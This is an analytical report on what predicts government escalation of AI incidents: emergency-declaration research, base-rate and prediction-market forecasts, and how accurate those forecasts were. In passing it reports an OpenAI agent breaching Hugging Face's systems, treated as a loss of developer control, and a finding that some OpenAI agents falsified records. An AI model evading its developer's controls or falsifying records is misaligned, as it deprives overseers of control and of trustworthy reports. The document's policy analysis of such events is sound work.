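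Which official hears of an event first may be a more useful sign. In June it was apparently Bessent, who runs a department with sanctions powers and was already handling Mythos. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that in July the White House named only Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as having been briefed. His office has no such powers. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still writing to ask the company for a briefing.

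A deadline is a stronger sign of escalation, but it gives little warning. In June, the letter came only hours after the 90-minute ultimatum. Legislators' questions, customers' lawsuits and officials' testimony come well after the decision.

Research on warnings helps explain why officials listened to Jassy. Christoph Meyer and two colleagues studied warnings about conflicts from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer 2020) reports that effective warners tended to know the decision-makers personally, understand their priorities, share their broad outlook, have a good record and take professional risks. Officials also responded better to advice they could act on the same day.

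Jassy and Amodei both had access. Jassy's warning concerned something Bessent already feared, while Amodei was arguing with people who had long distrusted his company. In October 2025 David Sacks had accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, with no known private appeal to a cabinet member.

Formal criteria would have ranked the two events differently. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight tests for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and applies them to ten incidents or variants. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". Three kinds of event escalate immediately, before anyone confirms harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss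 of control by the developer.

The July breach would probably have qualified as a loss of control. The Anthropic bypass fits none of the three, though it might have prompted an alert as a near miss. This mismatch makes the tests a poor way to predict what American officials will do, but it doesn't refute them, because they describe what governments should notice.

Gomez and colleagues also found that existing laws usually apply only after harm has occurred. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, judged that the July breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York. One California trigger applies without confirmed harm, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. METR later found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records, so lawyers could dispute whether the breach fell below California's threshold.

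### Research on what predicts a declared emergency

Economists have studied emergency declarations across far more cases. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) examined the first months of COVID-19, when nearly every government faced the same threat at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency. The study followed 158 countries day by day, up to any declaration, and estimated what made one more or less likely.

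Bjørnskov and Voigt compared constitutions using a two-part index. One part measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, including whose approval it needs. The other measures the powers it gains by doing so, such as suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the media. Governments that stood to gain more power were much more likely to declare an emergency, while the ease of declaring one made no clear difference.

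In the paper's estimates, governments were significantly more likely to declare an emergency as recorded infections rose, while hospital capacity had no clear effect. Its conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant" is therefore too strong. A fairer reading is that both the danger and the prospect of extra power mattered.

Some constitutions let the executive make rules by decree without declaring an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments treat such decrees as a substitute for emergency declarations, a finding that bears directly on export letters. Among democracies with weak decree powers, 79 per cent declared an emergency over COVID-19. Among those with strong decree powers, 41 per cent did so if an emergency would have brought few extra powers, and 60 per cent if it would have brought many. The pattern is less consistent among autocracies, where strong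 decree powers went with more declarations if an emergency brought little extra power.

An export letter is narrower than a decree because Congress delegated the power behind it, but both let officials act without declaring an emergency. If governments use such measures in place of emergency declarations when they respond to AI, counting declared emergencies will miss much of what they do.

The type of danger also matters. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) found in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* that when emergencies are easier to declare, governments declare more of them over natural disasters but not over political turmoil. An AI accident might resemble a natural disaster, and an AI attack by a rival might resemble political turmoil, but the study covers 1985 to 2014 and includes neither kind of AI event.

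*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) covers 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency when there were more terrorist incidents and less likely to do so in election years, perhaps because they expect emergencies to be unpopular. President Trump's grid emergency of August 2026, ten weeks before the midterm elections, is one exception.

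Who holds office may matter more in the United States. *Trump far outpaces predecessors in calling national emergencies* counted nine national emergencies in the first seven months of Trump's second term, so a general reluctance to use the power can't explain why he didn't declare one over the July breach.

Other COVID-19 research, summarised by idw, a German science news service, found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency if others in their region had done so, and less likely if they were well prepared for a pandemic. If the same is true of AI emergencies, the first declaration would make others more likely, and countries with capable AI regulators would declare fewer.

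### The theories against the table

The Copenhagen School expects leaders to persuade an audience before they take exceptional measures. Costa Rica fits this reasonably well, because its outgoing president had publicly accused the hackers before his successor declared an emergency. Estonian ministers accused Russia just as publicly but did not declare an emergency. In the June 2026 case, the public argument began after the order.

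The Paris School's emphasis on existing tools fits the letter to Anthropic and the Sony sanctions, which Obama imposed under an emergency already in force. It fits the Colonial case less well, because the pipeline regulator used a power it had left unused for 14 years, which was hardly a routine step.

Expert authority was a poor sign of escalation in both AI cases if we count only the experts who spoke in public. Many security specialists opposed the June order, and others wanted a stronger response in July. It was a better sign in June if the NSA's own specialists were behind the push for controls, but outsiders cannot check whether they were. As for threats to all humanity, none of the twelve cases led to binding joint limits on the danger, though the agreement between Obama and Xi on trade secrets came closest.

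Kingdon's theory of policy windows fits the timing best, but a prepared proposal seems to speed up escalation mainly when the officials who want it can also approve it. After the Colonial Pipeline attack and before the Anthropic order, the agency with the idea for a response could adopt it alone. In July the readiest proposal was the AI Kill Switch Act, which needed approval from both chambers of Congress and the president.

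### Disputed codings and missing cases

Several codings could reasonably go the other way, and some of them would change the result.

| Coding | Alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: foreign state "Part" | "No", if the military-intelligence argument was a pretext | The case escalated with neither a foreign danger nor disrupted services, so the main pattern fails |
| Anthropic: legal power "Part" | "No", if a court would have rejected the order | No condition is common to all eight cases, unless the column means a power that officials are willing to claim |
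| Anthropic: proposal "Part" | "No", if the anonymous accounts are wrong | Policy windows lose their best AI case |
| OpenAI: visible harm "No" | "Part", because Hugging Face had to rebuild systems | The contrast with June becomes sharper |
| Albania: not escalated | Escalated, if breaking off relations counts | The main pattern survives |

How the foreign danger in June is coded matters most. Reuters reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the military-intelligence risk. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he again referred to "diversion risks" (an item reaching the wrong user) when he withdrew the controls. This consistency is slight evidence against a pretext, but the export rules call for such wording, so a careful lawyer would have used it either way.

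The sample has larger problems. Nine of the twelve cases are American, and all twelve were chosen for their prominence, so the escalation rate of eight in twelve can't be treated as typical. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* lists 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. Coding a random sample of those would help, although the dataset relies on public information, so it would also miss attacks that stayed secret.

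China is absent from the table, although it has been preparing for AI emergencies. In April 2025 President Xi called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Without a well-documented Chinese case, we cannot tell whether the same conditions would matter there.

Secret government responses are the hardest gap to fill. When the White House presented its review framework to companies in August, it did not let them photograph the document, and the final version included no process for public incident reporting, Axios found. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* called the result a regulatory "black box". If officials now privately ask a company to delay a model and it agrees, the delay will look to outsiders like an ordinary schedule change.

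## Forecasts: how forecasters put a probability on escalation

Forecasters can estimate how likely officials are to declare an emergency over AI next year, even though twelve past cases are not enough to show whether they will. They usually write a question with a definite answer, find out how often similar events have happened, adjust that rate for present conditions, and combine several people's estimates. After the deadline, someone compares the estimates with what happened.

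### Writing the question

Every forecasting question needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the answer is yes or no. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) has unusually careful criteria. Forecasters had to estimate the probability that a government would announce by 31 July 2026 that someone in its country had achieved AGI. The announcement had to come from an official source and use the term "AGI" or its full form. Casual remarks, company statements and claims about "superintelligence" did not count. Anyone can check whether these criteria have been met, but the result depends more on the words officials choose than on what AI can do.

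Prediction markets need similar rules because their users bet on the answer. A contract might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 32 cents implies a probability of about 32 per cent. Struct's *Trump declares election interference national emergency?* gives the rules of one such market on Polymarket. Only a formal declaration under the National Emergencies Act that is explicitly about interference in elections counts as a yes, so speeches, social media posts and draft orders do not count. A market on an AI emergency could use almost the same wording, but there appears to be no public market directly on whether a president will declare one.

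Small differences in a contract's wording can change its price a lot. In July 2026 traders gave a 32 per cent chance that Trump would take any executive action on declaring an emergency over the midterm elections before 4 November. A narrower contract, tied to the specific language of election interference, stood at 14 per cent, according to Pythia's *The market is splitting Trump's emergency threat into two very different bets* (2026).

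### One question, three answers

Suppose someone had asked in January 2026, "Will the US treat AI as a national security emergency in 2026?" Here are three reasonable ways to make that question precise, with the answers as of 5 December.

| Wording | Answer | Why | Change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president declares a new national emergency in which AI is the main threat | No | He declared none | Count any new emergency whose text mentions AI, which lets in the August grid order |
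| A federal agency uses a national security power to restrict an American company's AI model | Yes | The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic of 12 June | Require the model to be under restriction at the end of the year |
| A senior public official calls AI a national emergency | Yes | Senator Sanders's speech of 2 December | Count only members of the executive branch |

The first answer could still change before the end of the year. If the question had not included the word "new", the answer could have become yes on 3 August, when Trump renewed the 2023 emergency over investment in Chinese technology, including AI.

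The second wording has a different problem, because controls can be lifted before the date the question asks about. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach to AI controls as volatile, and the June controls lasted only 18 days. A forecaster could have predicted them perfectly and still lost a bet on whether they would be in force in December. If the question had covered action against a company as well as a model, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk would have settled it in March. That designation has also lasted longer than the June controls, and OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) recorded it as still in place in September.

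All three wordings depend on public reports, so they would miss any delay that officials arranged privately with a company.

### Calculating a base rate

A base rate is how often events of a given class have happened in the past. Suppose that presidents declare a certain kind of emergency λ times a year on average, and that one declaration does not make the next more or less likely. The chance of no declaration in *t* years is then e<sup>−λt</sup>, so the chance of at least one is:

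1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>

Presidents declared five emergencies over technology in the 11.7 years between April 2015 and early December 2026. The average rate, λ, is therefore 5 ÷ 11.7, or 0.43 a year, which gives a 35 per cent chance of at least one new declaration in the next year. If only one of the five followed an incident, λ for declarations that follow an incident is 0.085 a year, and the chance of at least one in the next year is 8 per cent.

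The calculation overstates how common emergencies are because it starts on the day of the first one, so the period is certain to contain at least one. A better rule would choose the dates without looking at the cases. For example, a forecaster could count every new declaration under the National Emergencies Act since 1 January 2007 whose main subject is a technology or an attack on one. Renewals would not count. The total is still five, but over 19.9 years.

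| What counts | Period | Number | λ | Chance in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology is the main subject | From April 2015 | 5 | 0.43 | 35% |
| The same, leaving out the emergency that starts the clock | From April 2015 | 4 | 0.34 | 29% |
| Technology is the main subject | From January 2007 | 5 | 0.25 | 22% |
| The same, plus emergencies partly about hacking | From January 2007 | 7 | 0.35 | 30% |
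| A technology emergency that followed an incident | From April 2015 | 1 | 0.085 | 8% |
| A technology emergency that followed an incident | From January 2007 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| The order names AI as part of the threat | From January 2007 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |

The fourth row adds the emergencies declared in 2018 over foreign interference in elections and in 2021 over Russia. A forecaster could defend any of these rules, and they give estimates from 5 to 35 per cent. Even the only case in the rows about incidents, the 2015 cyber emergency, is doubtful, because the order itself does not link it to the Sony attack.

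Five cases are also very few. Under the fixed rule, a standard 90 per cent confidence interval for λ runs from about 0.10 to 0.53, which puts the yearly chance between 9 and 41 per cent. A forecaster who reports "22 per cent" without a range therefore overstates the precision of the estimate.

Forecasters also have to scale the annual rate to the time left. On 5 December 2026, 26 days remained in the year. At a rate of 0.25 technology emergencies a year, the chance of another before New Year was a little under 2 per cent.

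Emergencies can also come in bursts, which breaks the assumption that each is independent. Trump declared nine emergencies of all kinds in his first seven months back in office, most of them soon after he took office. The average rate over those seven months gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one in any three months, but it was a poor guide to the quieter months that followed. Traders who bet on whether he would declare another in the last quarter of 2025, a market that Struct also lists, needed to allow for the slowdown.

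### When there are no past cases

No president has declared an emergency because of an accident or attack involving an AI model, so the formula gives a probability of zero, which is clearly too low. Forecasters can correct this with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a declaration and one without. After *n* years with no case, the chance for the next year is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2).

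The difficulty is choosing *n*, the number of years to count. Counting the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 gives one in six, or 17 per cent. Counting the 20 years since 2007 gives 5 per cent, but for most of that time no AI system was capable enough to cause such an emergency. The four-year figure is more relevant but much less reliable. Even if the true chance had been 50 per cent every year, there would have been a one in sixteen chance of four years without a case.

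Another remedy is to split the event into steps that have happened, or nearly happened. Suppose that two AI-related events a year alarm senior officials, as in June and July 2026, and that half of them lead to a binding measure. If one binding measure in ten were a declared emergency, the rate would be 2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.1 a year, and the chance of a declaration in a given year would be about 10 per cent. If it were one in fifty, the chance would be about 2 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the estimate depends most on the share of binding measures that are declared emergencies. There are good reasons to set that share low, since an export letter is quicker than a declaration and requires no foreign threat.

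### Adjusting for the present and combining estimates

A forecaster who has a base rate then adjusts it for what is different now. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a 5 per cent chance is 1 to 19. If today's conditions are three times as common in the year before a declaration as in other years, the odds become 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. Nobody can measure that multiplier from the twelve cases compared earlier, so in practice it is a judgement.

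Faster AI progress is one reason to adjust upwards. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that AI is already speeding up research and that experts say superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. The government has relied on voluntary agreements since July, even after a serious breach, which is a reason to adjust downwards. A forecaster who has already raised the number of alarming events per year because models are improving would be counting the same evidence twice by then tripling the final odds for that reason.

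Forecasters can also revise an estimate as news comes in while a question is open. *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026), published by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, used one of those tools to estimate when Anthropic would restore Fable 5 after the June export controls. On 18 June the median date was 12 July, meaning that Fable 5 was as likely to return before that date as after it. The next day Trump said Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security, and the median moved to 7 July. After several more days without a deal, it moved to 9 July.

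The forecast depended on why officials had acted, which nobody outside the government knew, so the author made a separate forecast under each of four possible explanations.

| Explanation for the order | Probability | Median date for Fable's return | Chance of a negotiated compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly politics | 52% | 9 July | 49% |
| Fear of foreign access | 30% | 9 July | 54% |
| Sincere mistake | 10% | 3 July | 45% |
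| A truly dangerous capability | 8% | 18 September | 49% |

Multiplying the two percentages in each row and adding the results gives a 50 per cent overall chance of a compromise. That figure hardly depends on which explanation was right, so it is more robust than the date, which could be more than two months later if the model really was dangerous.

Most forecasts combine the views of several people. If five forecasters say 2, 5, 5, 10 and 60 per cent, the mean is about 16 but the median is only 5. Using the median limits the effect of one wild guess, but also that of one forecaster who may know something the others don't. Readers need to know which method a group uses. Sentinel, a forecasting and emergency response group, scans millions of news items a week for signs of catastrophe and publishes its team's probabilities. One reader of Sentinel's newsletter could not tell whether its ranges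 covered all its forecasters or only the middle half.

### What forecasters expect

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, published by the think tank IAPS, describes a three-hour workshop that produced the most thorough forecast of the government's role. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy looked at the evidence, made private estimates, discussed them and estimated again, without having to agree.

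A group of experts and forecasters estimated who would build the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster, assuming that this happens in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. On average, the group put the probability of a government-led project at 34 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 11 to 61 per cent. The experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28 per cent.

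The participants also had data on 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78 per cent of the megaprojects but only 23 per cent of past AI developments, so the choice of comparison mattered as much here as it does in counting emergencies. Participants' estimates changed little after the discussion.

The 34 per cent consists mostly of cooperative arrangements, so it is not a forecast of escalation. A consortium of laboratories accounts for 14 points, a single private contractor for 9 and a government laboratory for 4. The other 7 points involve coercion, with 4 for nationalising a company and 3 for compelling one by law. The June 2026 controls would not have counted, because Commerce neither directed Anthropic's training nor acquired its models. Participants also thought the government might miss its chance, because a system that speeds up research may do nothing dramatic enough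 to attract attention in time.

Metaculus, a website where people forecast for points instead of money, has several related questions. *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) and *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), which concerns the release of frontier models, both opened in June 2025. They appear to belong to the site's series on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the government becomes closely involved with the leading AI company. Far fewer people have forecast on *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) and *Will US government forbid an AI training run outside the US*. Another question, *US restricts compute before 2026?*, has already resolved.

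Other sites cover narrower subjects. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Lawfare. Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026) let people bet play money on the dispute. Manifold's *Will the Defense Production Act be invoked in 2026?* also uses play money but covers any use of the act. Octagon AI, which analyses prediction markets, describes a contract on Kalshi, a real-money exchange, about the government taking "operational control" of an AI company or project.

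| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast | Who took part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US limits computing power before 2026 (Metaculus) | Not available | – | 12 forecasters | Resolved no |
| US limits computing power before 2050 (Metaculus) | 39.9% | June 2026 | 106 forecasters | Pending |
| US controls an AI company or project before 2029 (Metaculus) | 23% | June 2026 | 111 forecasters | Pending |
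| US gains a formal veto over frontier releases before 2028 (Metaculus) | 10% | August 2025 | 72 forecasters | Pending |
| US forbids a training run abroad by 2038 (Metaculus) | 17.5% | December 2024 | 2 forecasters | Pending |
| "Soft nationalization" of a frontier AI company before 2030 (Metaculus) | 75% | Undated | 3 forecasters | Pending |
| US takes operational control of an AI company or project before 2030 (Octagon AI) | 40% | Spring 2026 | 419 contracts | Pending |
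| Defense Production Act used to compel Anthropic by July 2026 (Manifold) | 13% | March 2026 | 68 traders | Expired; no known use |
| Defense Production Act used at all in 2026 (Manifold) | 23% | 2026 | About 6 traders | Due 31 December |
| Another frontier laboratory gets an order like Anthropic's in 2026 (FutureSearch) | 12% | June 2026 | One author with AI | Due 31 December; none known |
| Binding US licensing or testing of frontier models in 2026 (FutureSearch) | 27% | June 2026 | One author with AI | Due 31 December; none known |

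The three forecasts of government control, at 23, 40 and 75 per cent, cover different events, so they are not necessarily inconsistent. The Kalshi contract allows a year longer than the Metaculus question. In Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, full nationalisation can mean meeting most of a list of conditions, such as staff becoming federal employees and the government owning all the research. "Soft" nationalisation can mean much less than a takeover, since it requires conditions from only two of three categories of federal oversight.

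Definitions cannot explain all of the gap. The 75 per cent comes from only three people, so one more forecaster could change it a lot. All 419 Kalshi contracts would have paid the winners no more than $419, so a well-informed trader had little reason to correct a bad price. In April the Kalshi price fell by nine points and rose by nine again two days later, with no obvious news. The 23 per cent deserves more weight because it comes from 111 forecasters and had moved only slightly, from 20 per cent when 82 had taken part.

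Traders in the six-person market on the Defense Production Act put the chance of any use in a whole year at 23 per cent. That figure is hard to defend unless they were thinking only of AI, because presidents have used the act in some form in most recent years, often to increase supplies of minerals or medical goods.

### How well the forecasts have done

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In mid-June, Kalshi reported that traders saw a 75 per cent chance that Anthropic would restore Fable before 17 July. Anthropic did, so that forecast scores (0.75 − 1)², or about 0.06.

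The return of Fable is the best test so far, because the outcome is public and forecasters had committed themselves to numbers.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, mid-June: access back before 1 July | 57% | No, by a day | 0.32 |
| Kalshi, mid-June: back before 10 July | 67% | Yes | 0.11 |
| Kalshi, mid-June: back before 17 July | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |
| FutureSearch, 23 June: back for Americans by 1 July | 29% | Yes | 0.50 |
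| FutureSearch, 23 June: back for foreigners by 1 July | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |

Commerce lifted the order on 30 June and Fable returned on 1 July. The first and fourth rows have opposite outcomes because one question uses "before" and the other uses "by". If the Kalshi question had used "by", its score would have been 0.18 instead of 0.32.

FutureSearch's author graded the forecast as good on three of its four main predictions. Its median date of 9 July was only eight days off, and it correctly predicted that Mythos 5 would return to vetted organisations first and that the dispute would end in a compromise. It was clearly wrong about foreign access, which the author had expected to take months longer to return, perhaps not until after 2026. That expectation was sensible because the order restricted foreigners, so their access looked like the hardest concession to win, but Commerce withdrew the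 whole order at once.

The author had also set aside a better forecast. On 20 June, FutureSearch (2026) had asked its AI system for the date directly, without the four explanations, and got a median of 2 July. The author thought this gave too much weight to Trump's friendly remarks and preferred the more elaborate model. This is a reason not to assume that a more detailed forecast is more accurate, though one case does not show that simpler forecasts are better.

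Elsewhere the forecasting record is limited. The Metaculus question on computing limits resolved no, as most people would probably have guessed. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation over using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. If Manifold's market on use of the Act therefore resolves no, its 13 per cent forecast would score 0.02. An earlier copy of Manifold's page shows the question about the designation as resolved yes, while a later one shows it open again at 97 per cent, possibly because Hegseth announced the designation several days before making it formal.

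Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative estimated the probability that the United States would impose new export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights in 2025. Their consensus fell from 56 per cent in July to 10 per cent in early December as the deadline approached. In June 2026 Commerce restricted two AI models by letter, too late to count for forecasters who had expected controls in 2025. Even with a later deadline, forecasters could have argued about whether the restrictions counted, because lawyers still disagree over whether the letter controlled the models' weights or only their use.

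### Can AI forecast this better than people?

AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records, on the ForecastBench test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reached a similar conclusion from competitions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans took the top two places and an AI came third. Newer models have been released since, so AI may now be ahead.

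Speed is the more useful advantage of AI forecasting here. One AI forecast described by Astral Codex Ten took five minutes and cost $8, while hiring a team of superforecasters can take weeks. A user could run all three wordings of the emergency question, and a dozen variants, in an afternoon. Large differences between the answers would show which words affected the forecast before anyone relied on it.

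The Forecasting Research Institute already does something like this for catastrophes. In September, the median forecast of the four leading models on its dashboard was a 0.47 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2030. The median for 2050 was 6 per cent, with the models ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. Human experts had said 2 per cent. These forecasts don't cover how governments respond to disasters, and officials have acted without a disaster before. They would be most useful as one input to a calculation like the one above, where a forecaster multiplies the rate of alarming events by the chance of each response.

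Success in forecasting competitions may not carry over to emergencies. Most contest questions concern elections, wars or prices over a few months, and Astral Codex Ten points out that there is much less evidence about how well forecasters predict strange or distant events. When its author asked two AI forecasting systems about a US-China treaty to slow AI, with technical checks on data centres, they put the probability at 1 and 2.2 per cent. He was not persuaded, partly because AI specialists have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting AI. Two systems that read the same news can also agree because they make the same mistake.

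Scores will not soon show which forecasters are more accurate. Suppose the true chance of a declared AI emergency is 5 per cent a year, and one forecaster always says 5 per cent while another always says 10. The first forecaster's Brier score would be better by an average of only 0.0025 per question. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 300 independent questions, and governments do not produce nearly that many AI-related events in a year.
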